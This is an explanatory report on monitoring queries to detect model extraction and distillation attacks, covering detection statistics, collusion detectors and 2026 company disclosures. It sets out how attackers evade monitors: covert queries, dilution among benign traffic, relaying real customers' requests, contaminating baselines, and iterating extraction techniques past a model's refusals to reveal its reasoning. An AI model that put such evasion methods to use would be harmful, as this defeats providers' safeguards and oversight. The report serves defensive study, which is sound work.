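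A proof that monitoring can prevent copying might go as follows. The monitor forces every client to send queries that look like random draws from the benign distribution. For some kinds of model, researchers believe that no practical algorithm can learn the model from random examples. If they are right, no client who passes the monitor will be able to copy such a model.

Karchmer's main result is that monitoring an account's queries can fail to reveal copying, because queries can look random without being random. He proves, under a cryptographic assumption, that no polynomial-time monitor can be both complete, in a basic sense, and sound for models that a polynomial-size decision tree can compute.

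The assumption concerns a problem called learning parity with noise. Someone chooses a secret set of positions in a string of bits. For each of many random strings, they announce whether the number of ones in the secret positions is odd or even, but they sometimes give the wrong answer. If the secret positions are the first, third and fourth, the string 10110 has three ones there, so the right answer is "odd". Anyone could find the secret by solving simple equations if there were no errors, but the errors make the best known methods take an enormous amount of time for long strings. Karchmer assumes that no method is dramatically faster.

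An attacker can use this difficulty to disguise its queries. In what Karchmer calls a covert learning attack, the attacker generates queries with a hidden structure and keeps the key to it. The key lets the attacker work out the model from the answers, but to an efficient monitor without the key, the queries look the same as a benign client's. A monitor that could tell them apart could also solve the noisy parity problem, and one that blocked them anyway would have to block benign clients too.

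The theorem doesn't apply to a provider who uses information beyond the queries, such as payment details or links between accounts, or to one who is willing to turn away many benign customers. It also concerns what happens as problems grow large, and doesn't estimate how many queries a covert attack on a particular image classifier or language model would need. The attackers in the experiments above didn't use covert attacks of this kind, and a monitor can still catch attackers who don't try to hide.

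## What happens when queries come from many users and many accounts?

Suppose a service receives ten million queries in a day and 100 of them are attacks. A detector that judges each query separately, with a detection rate of 95% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, would catch 95 of the attacks. It would also raise about 10,000 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in 100 would come from an attack. An analyst who took a minute on each alarm would need 21 eight-hour days to review one day's alarms.

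If a share q of the queries are attacks, the share of alarms that are genuine is

qd / (qd + (1 − q)f)

where d is the detection rate and f is the false-positive rate. When q is this small, f matters far more than d. Raising the detection rate to 100% would add only five genuine alarms. For half of the alarms to be genuine, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about one in 100,000. The jailbreak detector MTK already missed most GCG attacks at a rate of one in 1,000.

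A provider can reduce the number of false alarms by making fewer decisions. If it tested all its traffic together once a week, at a false-positive rate of 1%, it would have a false alarm about every two years. But in this example, the test would have to detect attacks that make up only 0.001% of the traffic.

### How ordinary traffic dilutes an attack

The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) can show how quickly the signal fades. The kernel in effect gives every query a list of features, and the MMD is the distance between the average lists of the two samples. Suppose a share r of the queries in a traffic window come from attackers. If the average is μ_B for benign queries and μ_A for attack queries, the average for the window is

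(1 − r)μ_B + rμ_A = μ_B + r(μ_A − μ_B)

When a fraction r of the queries in a window come from an attack, the window differs from benign traffic by r times as much as it would if every query came from the attack. The squared maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is therefore r² times its undiluted value. It falls to one hundredth of that value when r is 10%, one four-hundredth at 5%, and one ten-billionth at 0.001%.

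A larger window helps because it reduces random variation. Two benign samples of n queries also differ by chance, and if the calculation leaves out self-pairs, the typical size of that chance difference is proportional to 1/n. The attack stands out only when r² is large compared with 1/n, so the window needed grows roughly as 1/r². If 100 queries are enough when half of them are attacks, the rule gives these figures:

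| Share of attack queries | Window needed | Attack queries in the window |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 50 |
| 10% | 2,500 | 250 |
| 5% | 10,000 | 500 |
| 1% | 250,000 | 2,500 |

Dilution therefore gives the attacker more answers before the test has enough data. An attacker who sends 1% of the traffic gets 50 times as many answers as one who sends 50%, and pays nothing extra if other customers send the rest.

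### Testing a window of traffic

*An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (Liu, Guo and Dong, 2026) applies this principle to language models. Its detector turns each query into an embedding, compares the window with 20 equally large batches of past benign queries, and averages the 20 MMD² values. The researchers set the threshold at the 95th percentile of the results from comparing benign batches with one another, so the provider needs no examples of attacks.

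They tested the detector on 14 combinations of attack queries and normal queries. The attackers sent medical questions, reading-comprehension prompts or text derived from Wikipedia. The normal queries included film reviews, news articles and medical questions that real people had asked a chatbot. Each window held 1,500 queries, and the researchers adapted several older detectors to the same windows for comparison:

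| Detector | False-positive rate | 5% attack queries | 10% | 25% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | 0.3% | 59.0% | 93.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 14.2% | 70.5% | 83.2% | 91.9% | 99.0% |
| SEAT | 13.6% | 31.7% | 64.5% | 93.2% | 97.9% |

The Mahalanobis detector caught more of the most diluted attacks but also flagged one benign window in seven. The original version of PRADA, which tests the distances between one account's queries, worked badly on text. It flagged 51.6% of benign users and 49.0% of attackers.

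The threshold flagged 0.3% of benign windows, although a threshold at the 95th percentile might be expected to flag 5%. The averaging probably explains the lower rate, since an average of 20 comparisons varies less than the single comparisons used to set the threshold.

Detection improved with window size, as the 1/r² rule predicts. On five of the combinations, with attackers sending 5% of the queries, the detection rate rose from 1.2% with windows of 100 queries to 74.4% with windows of 1,500. Lowering the threshold to the 90th percentile raised the rate for the larger windows to 83.6%, but the false-positive rate was then 1.6%.

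Liu and colleagues also tested attackers who chose queries that resembled benign ones. On film reviews, this lowered detection at a 5% share from 84% to 70% for the more successful method. The copied model's accuracy also fell, from 76.4% to 67.4%. The researchers tried only two methods on one task and note that stronger attackers could do better.

The false-positive rate is harder to rely on. The benign windows and the reference batches came from the same collection of queries, so they differed only by chance, whereas real traffic also changes from week to week. In *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, Khilar (2026) ran the same kind of MMD test on real chat logs, with a threshold meant to flag 1% of benign windows. The test flagged 11.6% of them and caught 60% of the simulated campaigns that sent maths questions.

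### Joining accounts together

An alarm from a window test shows that the traffic has changed, but not which accounts changed it. Testing each account separately wouldn't solve this. Schwarzer, Loevenich and colleagues (2026), in *AI Model Extraction Attacks*, found that defences which test each client separately fail against attackers who coordinate several clients. The provider needs a way to find accounts that are working together.

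An early attempt measured how much several users could learn by sharing their answers. Kesarwani, Mukhoty and colleagues (2017), in *Model Extraction Warning in MLaaS Paradigm*, designed a monitor for decision trees, models that sort each input through a series of simple tests until it reaches a "leaf" with a label. The monitor trains its own tree on a user's queries and answers, then checks how well that tree sorts a set of validation examples S. It measures this by the information gain

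IG = H(S) − Σ (|S_l| / |S|) H(S_l)

where S_l is the set of examples that reach leaf l, and H is the entropy, a measure of how mixed the labels are. The user's extraction status is this gain as a percentage of the gain from the provider's own tree.

For example, suppose the validation set holds 100 loan applications, half approved and half refused. Its entropy is 1 bit. The provider's tree separates the two groups perfectly, so its gain is also 1 bit. A user's tree produces two leaves of 50 applications, each with 90% of one label and 10% of the other. The entropy of each leaf is about 0.47 bits, so the gain is 0.53 bits and the extraction status is 53%.

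To check for collusion, the monitor pools the queries of several users and calculates one status for the group. Testing every group is impossible on a large service, since 10,000 users can form more than 800 million billion groups of five. The monitor therefore starts with the user who has learned the most and repeatedly adds whichever user raises the group's status the most, which takes about 50,000 checks for a group of five.

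Kesarwani and colleagues also designed a version that uses fewer resources by recording only the range of values each user has explored within each leaf. In one test of it, ten attackers sent 1,000 queries each. The extraction status was 28% for one user, 51% for three together and 69% for five together.

These figures measure how much a group could know if its members cooperated, but not whether they do. Five unconnected customers could reach a high joint status through heavy ordinary use. The experiment had no benign users, and the paper gives no false-alarm rate. In *FDINET*, Yao, Li and colleagues (2023) ran a version of the monitor on image classifiers, and it gave benign clients high scores.

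Yao and colleagues' own method compares accounts in pairs. For each image an account sends, it measures the distance to typical training images of the class the model assigns, at five layers of the network. It then uses a t-test, a standard test for a difference between two averages, on the two accounts' distances. If the p-value is above 0.05, it classifies the accounts as colluding. In a simulation with 100 clients, 2 to 20 of them colluding, the reported accuracy was over 91%.

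The method treats two accounts as colluding when a test finds no significant difference between them. This reverses the usual logic of a statistical test, because failing to find a difference is weak evidence that two accounts are the same. The result also depends heavily on the amount of data. Suppose the averages of two unrelated customers differ by a tenth of a standard deviation. With 50 measurements from each, the t-statistic is 0.1 / √(2/50) = 0.5 and the p-value is about 0.6, so the method would classify them as colluding. With 5,000 from each, the t-statistic is 5 and the p-value is below one in a million, so it would classify them as unconnected.

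The simulated clients sent 50,000 queries each, far more than an attacker with thousands of accounts would need to send from any one account. To save time, the system also discarded clients that looked benign on their own before it compared pairs, so it would miss colluding accounts that each look normal. The accuracy formula seems to cover only pairs of colluding clients. If so, the 91% does not measure how often the method would link two honest customers.

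### Ordinary users who act alike

Unrelated users often send similar queries at the same time. Hundreds of students may ask about the same problem on the night before a deadline, and a company's software may send prompts from one template through several accounts. Khilar calls this benign coordination. Any detector that looks for the most coordinated group in a week's traffic will find one, even if nobody is attacking the service. The threshold has to be above the scores that such groups normally reach, so the detector will miss attack campaigns that score no higher than these groups.

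In one of Khilar's simulations, 100 accounts, 20 of them attackers, sent images to a classifier. Detectors that used the images' embeddings caught every campaign when benign users were only weakly coordinated, but none when each window contained a tight group of ten benign accounts with a shared interest.

Khilar also proved a limit for attackers who behave exactly like a benign group. Suppose such a group appears in a share p of ordinary weeks, and that its queries have the same joint distribution as the attackers'. The group must also be independent of the rest of the traffic. If the provider allows false alarms in at most a share α of ordinary weeks, then the power of any test, meaning its chance of detecting the campaign, is at most

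α / p

If the provider accepts a false-alarm rate of α = 1% and the benign group appears in p = 10% of ordinary weeks, the test's power is at most 10%. In 1,000 ordinary weeks, the provider accepts at most ten false alarms. The benign group appears in 100 of those weeks, so the test can raise an alarm in at most ten of them. An attacked week looks statistically the same as one of those 100, so its chance of raising an alarm is also at most 10%.

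Allowing false alarms in 5% of weeks would raise the limit to 50%. If the benign group appeared every week, the limit would equal the false-alarm rate, and the test would be useless against that campaign. Like Karchmer's theorem, the limit applies only to monitors that rely on the queries alone. Few attackers will match a benign group exactly, so detection in practice depends on how much they differ from the service's usual groups.

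### A detector for groups

Khilar studied this question using WildChat, a public log of ChatGPT conversations. Its first part holds about a million messages from 98,331 IP addresses over 56 weeks, and Khilar treated each address as an account. A simulated attacker controlled 50 accounts that together sent about 1,640 queries a week. Each account sent about as many queries as a typical user, so none stood out by volume.

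The main detector works as follows:

1. It summarises the embeddings of each account's queries as a fingerprint of the topics the account asks about.
2. It compares each fingerprint with ordinary traffic from the previous four weeks, allowing for the popularity of each topic. The result is a list of numbers that describes how the account deviates from normal.
3. It subtracts the week's average deviation, so that a topic everyone is discussing has less influence.
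4. It looks for a group of accounts that deviate in the same direction.
5. It scores the group, and raises an alarm if the score is higher than 99% of the scores from past weeks.

When attackers mix their queries with ordinary text, their deviations become smaller but change direction much less, so it is important to compare directions instead of sizes. Suppose three attacking accounts deviate by (1.0, 0.1), (1.2, −0.1) and (0.9, 0), where the first number measures an excess of maths and the second an excess of chemistry. A student who asks only about chemistry deviates by (0.1, 5). A method that gives more weight to larger deviations will single out the student. If the detector ignores size and compares accounts only with one another, the similarity between any two attackers is at least 0.98 on a scale from −1 to 1, while the student's similarity to each attacker is at most 0.12.

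The score compares how concentrated the group's queries are at two scales:

T = log S_broad − log S_fine

Each S is 1 for unrelated queries and higher for concentrated ones. S_broad measures whether the queries share a general topic, and S_fine measures whether they are near-copies. With invented values of 20 for S_broad and 2 for S_fine, a group asking varied questions about one subject scores about 2.3. Queries built from a company's template might have values of 20 and 15, for a score of only 0.3.

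Khilar expected this score to pick out machine-generated training questions, which are usually varied, but the experiments did not support this. In one comparison, an early version of the detector caught 94% of campaigns that used maths questions written by people and 79% of those that used generated ones. The detector appears to respond to any group that concentrates on a topic unusual for the service, whatever the group's purpose.

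### The test on 17 later weeks

Khilar had adjusted the detectors after seeing their results on the same 24 weeks of data, which tends to make results look too good. For the final test, Khilar therefore fixed every setting and ran the detectors once on 17 later weeks, from May to September 2024. This table compares three ways of choosing the suspicious group. The third considers up to 20 groups and keeps the highest score.

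| Traffic | Chosen by size | Chosen by direction | By direction, up to 20 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign windows (false alarms) | 1.8% | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| Campaign of maths questions | 86% | 100% | 97% |
| The same, half ordinary text | 0% | 57% | 0% |
| Campaign of random user prompts | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Benign maths benchmark, ten accounts | 87% | 100% | 97% |
| Benign maths benchmark, three accounts | 88% | 34% | 93% |

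All three detectors caught 86% to 100% of the campaigns that looked like a training data set across the settings tested. Only the method that chose one group by direction caught campaigns mixed with ordinary text. It caught 50% to 57% of these in repeated runs of the main test, 89% with a different sentence encoder, and 96% when each window held all of a week's reasonably active accounts.

The false-alarm rate was about 2%, twice the intended 1%. This estimate is rough because each detector's false alarms came from only two or three of the 17 weeks.

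Developers often test a language model with a benchmark, which is a standard set of questions. A customer who did so from ten accounts set off the detectors as often as an attacker copying the model. A benchmark covering many subjects was less of a problem in the earlier weeks, when it triggered the size-based detector only 2% to 7% of the time. Because a flagged group may be harmless, the provider would still have to investigate it before closing its accounts.

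This is one preprint by a single author, and the data are consumer chats, not the API traffic that a company copying a model would probably generate. An internet address can also cover a whole office or only part of one person's activity. Perhaps most importantly, the attackers made up 14% to 50% of the accounts in each window, whereas the same 50 attackers would make up 0.05% of the accounts on a service with 100,000.

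### When attackers are a small minority

At shares of 2.5% or below, Khilar found no detector that combined a usable detection rate with a false-alarm rate near 1%. To find out why, Khilar kept the campaign the same and added more benign accounts. These are the results for the detector that chose its group by size:

| Accounts | Share of attackers | Campaigns detected | Campaigns detected if the attackers are known |
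|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 20% | 100% | 100% |
| 1,000 | 5% | 80% | 100% |
| 2,500 | 2% | 42% | 100% |
| 5,000 | 1% | 15% | 100% |
| 10,000 | 0.5% | 0% | 100% |

For the last column, Khilar gave the detector the correct list of attackers to score. Their score was above the threshold every time, so the campaign was still distinctive, and the detector had failed because it chose the wrong accounts to score.

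Considering up to 20 groups largely solved that problem, with detection rates of 93% to 100% for unmixed campaigns among as many as 10,000 accounts. But in these tests, as in those in the table, Khilar set the thresholds from the benign test windows, which a provider could not do in advance. With thresholds set from past data, the lowest false-alarm rate was 5%. The larger populations also combined accounts from different weeks, which probably removed some of the benign coordination that a real service of that size would have.

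Query monitoring worked much better when the provider had already identified some of the attackers. If shared payment details or network addresses revealed 30% of a campaign's accounts, searching for accounts that deviated in the same direction recovered 96% to 100% of the whole group. This test also used favourable thresholds and assumed that the provider knew how many accounts the campaign had.

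A provider could also investigate a suspicious group by slowing down its accounts at random times and checking whether other accounts take over the work. Because the times are random, changes in ordinary traffic can't bias the result. In Khilar's simulations, the test detected every campaign that moved its work to other accounts, provided that about half the attackers were in the slowed group. But it also flagged a benign team that shared a queue of tasks in 82% to 98% of runs.

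### Drift and contaminated baselines

All of these detectors depend on a record of normal traffic, which goes out of date. Khilar set thresholds once from early weeks, aiming for a false-alarm rate of 1%, but the rate in later weeks was 12%. Such drift can matter more than how well a detector ranks attacks. On the earlier chat logs, the MMD test had an AUC of 94% for campaigns of maths questions, compared with 88% for the detector that chose groups by size. But the MMD test's false-alarm rate was 11.6%, while the group detector's was 0.7% because its threshold stayed accurate from week to week.

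Creating artificial benign weeks from randomly chosen accounts makes the threshold too low, because it breaks up the groups of ordinary users that cause false alarms. Khilar instead scored whole past weeks, comparing each with the four weeks before it.

The amount of benign coordination also changes over time. Khilar measured it by comparing the strongest shared direction in real traffic with the strongest one left after shuffling the queries among accounts. The ratio was 1.14 in the earlier weeks, when ordinary users were barely more coordinated than chance, and 2.22 in the 17 later weeks. A provider could calculate this ratio from its own logs without any examples of attacks, and Khilar recommends doing so before relying on a detector.

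Regularly updating the baseline creates another risk, because attack traffic can get into the data that define "normal". Liu and colleagues added attack queries to their supposedly benign reference data and recalculated the threshold:

| Attack queries in the reference data | False-positive rate | Detection at a 5% attack share | Detection at a 10% attack share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.1% | 59.7% | 90.0% |
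| 1% | 1.1% | 31.0% | 88.6% |
| 5% | 62.7% | 0.3% | 57.4% |
| 10% | 93.9% | 62.6% | 0.0% |

When attack queries make up 5% of the reference data, a window with the same share of attacks matches that data, so the detector almost never flags it. Clean windows no longer match, and the detector flags most of them. The same happens when both shares are 10%.

Khilar found similar damage when a campaign was already active during the weeks used for calibration. In the final 17 weeks, the detector that chose one group by direction caught 98% of these campaigns when calibrated on clean data and 32% when calibrated on contaminated data. For the version that considered up to 20 groups, the rate fell from 89% to zero. A longer history doesn't necessarily help, because if the threshold is the 99th percentile of past scores, a campaign present in just over 1% of past windows can determine it.

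A baseline frozen before the campaign would be clean but out of date. In the earlier weeks, contamination reduced the size-based detector's detection rate from 95% to 12%. Switching to a frozen reference raised it to 44%, with a false-alarm rate of 5.2%. Khilar advises providers to keep both frozen and updated baselines and to watch for changes in the threshold.

### How long an attacker can stay hidden

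A campaign that avoids detection in one week may still be detectable over several. If the weekly scores are independent and the campaign continues, the best possible test needs on average about

ln(1/α) / D

weeks to detect it. D measures how much evidence an average week provides, and is the relative entropy between the distributions of scores with and without the campaign. For α = 1%, the numerator is 4.6, so a campaign with D = 1.5 lasts about three weeks and one with D = 0.3 about 15. Blending in with ordinary users reduces D, which delays detection but doesn't prevent it unless D reaches zero.

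The delay can still be long enough to matter. Khilar tried a method that accumulates evidence and keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm at 1%. In the final weeks, using the scores from the size-based detector, it typically caught campaigns of maths questions in the third week, but after 16 weeks it had not caught campaigns that were half ordinary text. Khilar did not run this test with the detector that chose groups by direction, which had been much better at catching mixed campaigns.

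Avoiding detection can also reduce what the attacker learns. Khilar trained a small language model on the questions and answers that each campaign would have collected. The model initially solved 3.5% of the problems in a school maths benchmark. Training on 3,000 questions from the easily detected campaign raised its score by 10.4 percentage points. The best campaign that avoided every detector raised it by only 4.4 points, because the attacker had too few questions that were both useful and typical of real users.

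How difficult this was for the attacker depended on what the attacker's model could already do. A different model with some existing maths ability gained 9.8 points from only 100 questions, and mixing in ordinary text made no measurable difference. The results for hidden campaigns are also imprecise, since they come from one model and amount to 4 to 18 extra correct answers out of 400.

An attacker who runs a service with real customers would not have this shortage of natural questions. If the attacker forwards the customers' requests, the queries may have the same distribution as ordinary traffic, and the α / p limit could apply in full. The accounts might still look unusual if each one mixes requests from many people or forwards only the most valuable ones. Khilar did not simulate this kind of campaign.

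## What have AI companies detected in practice?

Several AI companies disclosed attempts to copy their models during 2026. Anthropic's September report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), describes campaigns in which rival companies forwarded their own customers' requests to Claude. These disclosures are the main public evidence of what monitoring finds outside experiments, but they are also accusations against competitors, based on logs that outsiders can't inspect. They give no detection rates because a company can't count the campaigns it failed to notice.

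### The campaigns

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with Claude, each made up of one request and the model's answer (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*). Anthropic attributed over 13 million of them to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. The same month, Google reported a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts against its Gemini model, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*.

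The campaigns in Anthropic's September report are much larger. The biggest, which Anthropic attributes to Alibaba, involved over 151 million exchanges between May and July. At its peak, more than 3,500 accounts sent nearly 3 million requests a day. More accounts were involved overall, since the first of the campaign's two main pools held nearly 5,000.

Anthropic also says that Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude in ten days through 5,380 fraudulent accounts. The customers thought they were using Kimi, but their answers came from Claude. Anthropic accuses DeepSeek of relaying requests in the same way, and Xiaomi of replaying its users' saved conversations through Claude to produce training data.

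OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September, describes attempts to extract "protected reasoning", the working that a model produces before it answers and OpenAI hides from users. The activity began at a low volume on 1 July, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities*. On 24 and 25 July, OpenAI saw 16,000 requests that fitted an extraction pattern, from more than 4,000 users. It then found related prompts from a cluster of more than 15,000 users, and says it had fully disrupted the campaign by 28 July. Tom's Hardware, in *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*, notes that OpenAI did not say how many attempts succeeded.

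The totals are hard to compare because they cover different periods and count different things. Dividing them by the number of accounts and days gives a better idea of what a monitor would have seen from one account:

| Campaign | Requests | Accounts | Days | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, at its peak | nearly 3 million | over 3,500 | 1 | about 850 |
| Zhipu, extracting reasoning | 770,609 | 273 | 10 | about 280 |
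| Xiaomi, replayed conversations | over 400,000 | over 1,500 | 20 | about 13 |
| Moonshot, relayed requests | almost 300,000 | 5,380 | 10 | about 6 |
| OpenAI's July spike | 16,000 | over 4,000 | 2 | about 2 |

The last row counts only requests that fitted the extraction pattern, so those users may have sent others. Even so, only the first two rows look like heavy use, and a developer who runs a coding assistant all day might match the second. The average account in the Moonshot relay sent about 56 requests over the ten days. PRADA and VarDetect, two of the monitors that test one account at a time, need about 100 queries from an account before they can assess it.

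### The signals

The companies published some of the signals that they associate with these campaigns. Google's figure is a volume only. The other three disclosures give more detail:

| Signal | Anthropic, February | Anthropic, September | OpenAI, September | Type of anomaly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volume | Over 16 million exchanges | Over 151 million from Alibaba alone | 16,000 matching requests in two days | Point, if the unit is an account or a day |
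| Repeated prompts | Variations of one prompt, tens of thousands of times | A fixed instruction in each request from Alibaba's pipeline | One extraction pattern from thousands of users | Collective |
| Timing | Synchronised traffic across accounts | Traffic that moved to other accounts after a ban | Three quiet weeks, then a spike | Collective |
| Payment | Payment methods shared between accounts | Virtual and stolen cards | Not disclosed | Collective or contextual |
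| Network data | Related IP addresses and infrastructure | Networks of proxies | Related networks, without details | Collective or contextual |
| Account history | Fraudulent accounts, often in schemes for students, researchers or start-ups | False identities and disposable email addresses | Fraudulent accounts | Contextual |

Only the repeated prompts come from the content of the queries. A provider could collect the other five signals without reading a single prompt.

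Anomalies in payment and network data can be contextual as well as collective. A company often pays for all its staff with one card, so a shared card is normal in that context, but it is suspicious when the account holders claim to be unrelated.

Anthropic's description of the repeated prompts closely matches the definition of a collective anomaly. Its example is a request for careful data analysis that could have come from any customer. The pattern appears only when variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow capability. But a business that runs one template over its documents can also produce such a pattern, so the provider needs other signals to tell the two apart.

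Another case in the September report resembles the search for an adversarial image. One company sent Claude over 12,000 test requests, each using a different technique to extract Claude's reasoning. Anthropic says that Claude rejected the vast majority, but that the company then used the successful techniques in a larger campaign. A stateful detector could have examined the long sequence of failed attempts, but they may not have looked alike because the company deliberately varied the technique.

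Some of the evidence has little to do with outliers. Anthropic uses classifiers trained to detect a known kind of attack, attempts to extract reasoning, whether it is common or rare. Anthropic identified the companies responsible from details such as request metadata that matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It also compared the timing of MiniMax's campaign with the company's public product plans. MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release. This would be a weak signal by itself, since many ordinary customers also switch to new models.

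The disclosures don't show which signal came first. A statistical test may have found a cluster of similar prompts, which investigators then confirmed using payment records. Or investigators may have started from a known proxy network and noticed the similar prompts later. Khilar's simulations suggest that starting from a known network is much easier.

### Why relayed requests are harder to detect

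An attacker who spreads one prompt template over many accounts can hide it from per-account monitors, but the prompts still form a tight cluster in a window of traffic pooled across accounts. If the accounts instead forward questions from real people, pooling reveals much less, because the combined traffic looks like that of an ordinary chatbot. The provider also can't infer the attacker's purpose from the wording, because the people who wrote the questions weren't trying to copy a model.

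A relay may still leave traces, because the customers of one chatbot can differ from those of another in language, location and interests. Anthropic says that most of the accounts in the Moonshot relay appeared to be in Singapore and Japan, while one of the relayed requests concerned footage from hundreds of surveillance cameras in Chengdu. A mismatch between an account's apparent location and the subject of its queries is a contextual anomaly, but it is weak evidence because people often work on the affairs of another country.

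Requests from an account that many people use may also cover more subjects and writing styles than one person's would. This variety is hard to measure from 56 requests, and a legitimate app can produce it too by sending all its users' queries through one account. In a separate case in the September report, an account belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers.

Groups of linked accounts don't always correspond to a single attacker either. Anthropic describes one proxy network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with unrelated customers' requests. Some of the accounts in Alibaba's second pool also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. A provider could identify such a network and still not know which of its requests were part of a distillation campaign.

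Relaying is easier to detect when the attacker also wants the model's hidden reasoning. The relay collects only the visible answers. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek sent Claude further requests to recover the reasoning behind those answers. Few ordinary customers have any use for such requests, so a classifier can look for them even when the original questions were normal.

### What US agencies advise

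In their joint advisory *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI recommend that AI companies look for anomalous prompts, accounts, networks and behaviour. In particular, they advise companies to compare each account's use with its subscription, and to watch for new accounts that immediately reach maximum use and personal accounts with the throughput of a large business.

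All three are contextual anomalies at the account level. Suppose a personal subscription allows 200 requests a day and a typical subscriber sends 15, or 7.5% of the limit. An account that sends 195 every day uses 97.5%, which would be unusual for one person. A company with 200 employees might send 5,000 requests a day on a business plan, but that is only 25 per employee. Comparing an account's use with what is normal for its type of plan is useful because, according to the NSA, CISA and FBI, Chinese companies save money by buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among teams of developers.

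New accounts need to be compared with each other because most customers take time to find uses for a service. Reaching the usage limit on the first day is unusual for a new account, even if many older accounts also reach it. Some of these customers will be businesses moving an existing product from another provider.

This advice would help more with the Alibaba campaign than with the Moonshot relay, where the average account sent six requests a day. The agencies also recommend that model companies, cloud platforms and resellers share what they find, because attackers deliberately spread their work among them. If an attacker divides 9,000 similar prompts equally among three providers, each sees only 3,000. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* reports that OpenAI shares technical signs of these campaigns with other providers.

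The third recommendation is to subtly alter the answers given to suspected distillers, so that those answers are less useful for training. Juuti and colleagues suggested something similar for image classifiers, with the same risk to customers flagged by mistake. Attackers might also notice the changes, since the NSA, CISA and FBI themselves say that the distillers use "sophisticated quality evaluation frameworks" to detect such countermeasures.

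### Claims of improvement since October

On 12 October, Anthropic said that new safeguards had cut the number of hidden reasoning tokens extracted in distillation attacks by about 90% to 99%, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*.

Anthropic had introduced several measures together. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* groups them into three:

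- Controls on how reasoning data can move between accounts. With one recent model, for example, only the organisation that made a request can use the reasoning from it.
- A two-stage classifier that blocks attempts to extract reasoning.
- Restrictions on persistent abusers, including bans, limits on use and charges for blocked queries.

The first measure would reduce what attackers collect even if Anthropic never detected them. The classifier looks for a known kind of request. The work behind the bans is closest to outlier detection, because Anthropic links accounts by repeated requests, similar wording, payment methods and query pace, as KultureGeek describes in *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques*. Anthropic has not published a separate figure for each measure, so it is unclear how much of the fall came from anomaly detection.

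KultureGeek also points out that no independent body has audited Anthropic's own figures. They cover only Anthropic's platform, and some distillers may have moved to other providers. Anthropic can presumably count only the extraction it detects, so a method that escaped its classifiers would make the fall look larger than it was.

Anthropic also claims a false-positive rate below 0.1%. The Tribune reports this rate for the classifier but doesn't say whether the rate counts requests, conversations or accounts. If it counts accounts, fewer than one legitimate customer in 1,000 is wrongly flagged. If it counts requests and false alarms are independent, a rate of 0.1% would give a customer who sends 1,000 legitimate requests a 63% chance of at least one false alarm.

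Since 24 September, Anthropic has billed customers for some blocked requests when it estimates the filter's error rate at below 0.1%, according to KultureGeek. This billing suggests that Anthropic counts requests. It also means that customers could have to pay for requests blocked by mistake. Anthropic says it has turned away significant revenue and trillions of tokens of traffic.

OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published in November, describes a test in which automated attackers adapted their methods to recover reasoning from an earlier request. They succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra with the new ones. For reasoning from the current request, the rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%, according to Asianet Newsable.

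This test is demanding because the attackers adapt, although OpenAI ran it internally. It measures how well the whole system, including changes to the model's training, protects the reasoning, so it doesn't show how often OpenAI's monitoring detects a campaign. OpenAI says it detected several campaigns during the year and acted against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week, but it doesn't estimate how many of those accounts belonged to innocent customers.

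### Replies and doubts

China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the US allegations on 9 September, saying that they had no factual or legal basis and that distillation is a widely used and neutral technique, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. In July, Moonshot denied creating its Kimi K3 model through distillation, according to Tom's Hardware. That denial came before the September reports, so it doesn't address the claim that Moonshot relayed customers' requests. Z.ai, Zhipu's name outside China, did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about Anthropic's October claims.

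The published evidence against particular companies varies. Anthropic names the kinds of data it used and says other companies had, in some cases, seen the same actors on their platforms. OpenAI attributes a "core cluster" of the July campaign against it to people associated with Moonshot, but says it is unclear whether all the activity came from one actor. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, notes that OpenAI gave no technical evidence for the attribution. OpenAI told him it was withholding further information "for security reasons".

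The dates in the government advisory are inconsistent. The agencies say that DeepSeek distilled several American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. They include GPT-5 among these models, but OpenAI released it in August 2025, months after R1 came out. The agencies may have meant later versions of R1 and V3, but they don't say so.

It is also unclear whether large-scale distillation is unlawful. LawAI, which publishes commentary on AI law, considers a trade-secret claim very unlikely to succeed under current US law. It argues that distillation isn't theft merely because it breaks a service's terms of use. In its view, the more serious legal question is whether the distillers used false identities or bypassed access limits. Evidence about accounts could therefore matter more in court than evidence that the prompts were unusual.

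The disclosures also do not show how much the accused companies gained. The NSA, CISA and FBI call distillation the "critical core" of these companies' model development. Anthropic says its research found that distillation can bring significant gains with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. But Anthropic has an interest in the question, since it used its February disclosure to argue for export controls on advanced chips.

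The number of exchanges is also a poor measure of what a company gained from them. Anthropic attributes over 3 million exchanges in ten days to Zhipu, but says Zhipu used most of them to clean up data it had already collected. Counting each of these as a new training example would greatly overstate how much new data Zhipu obtained.

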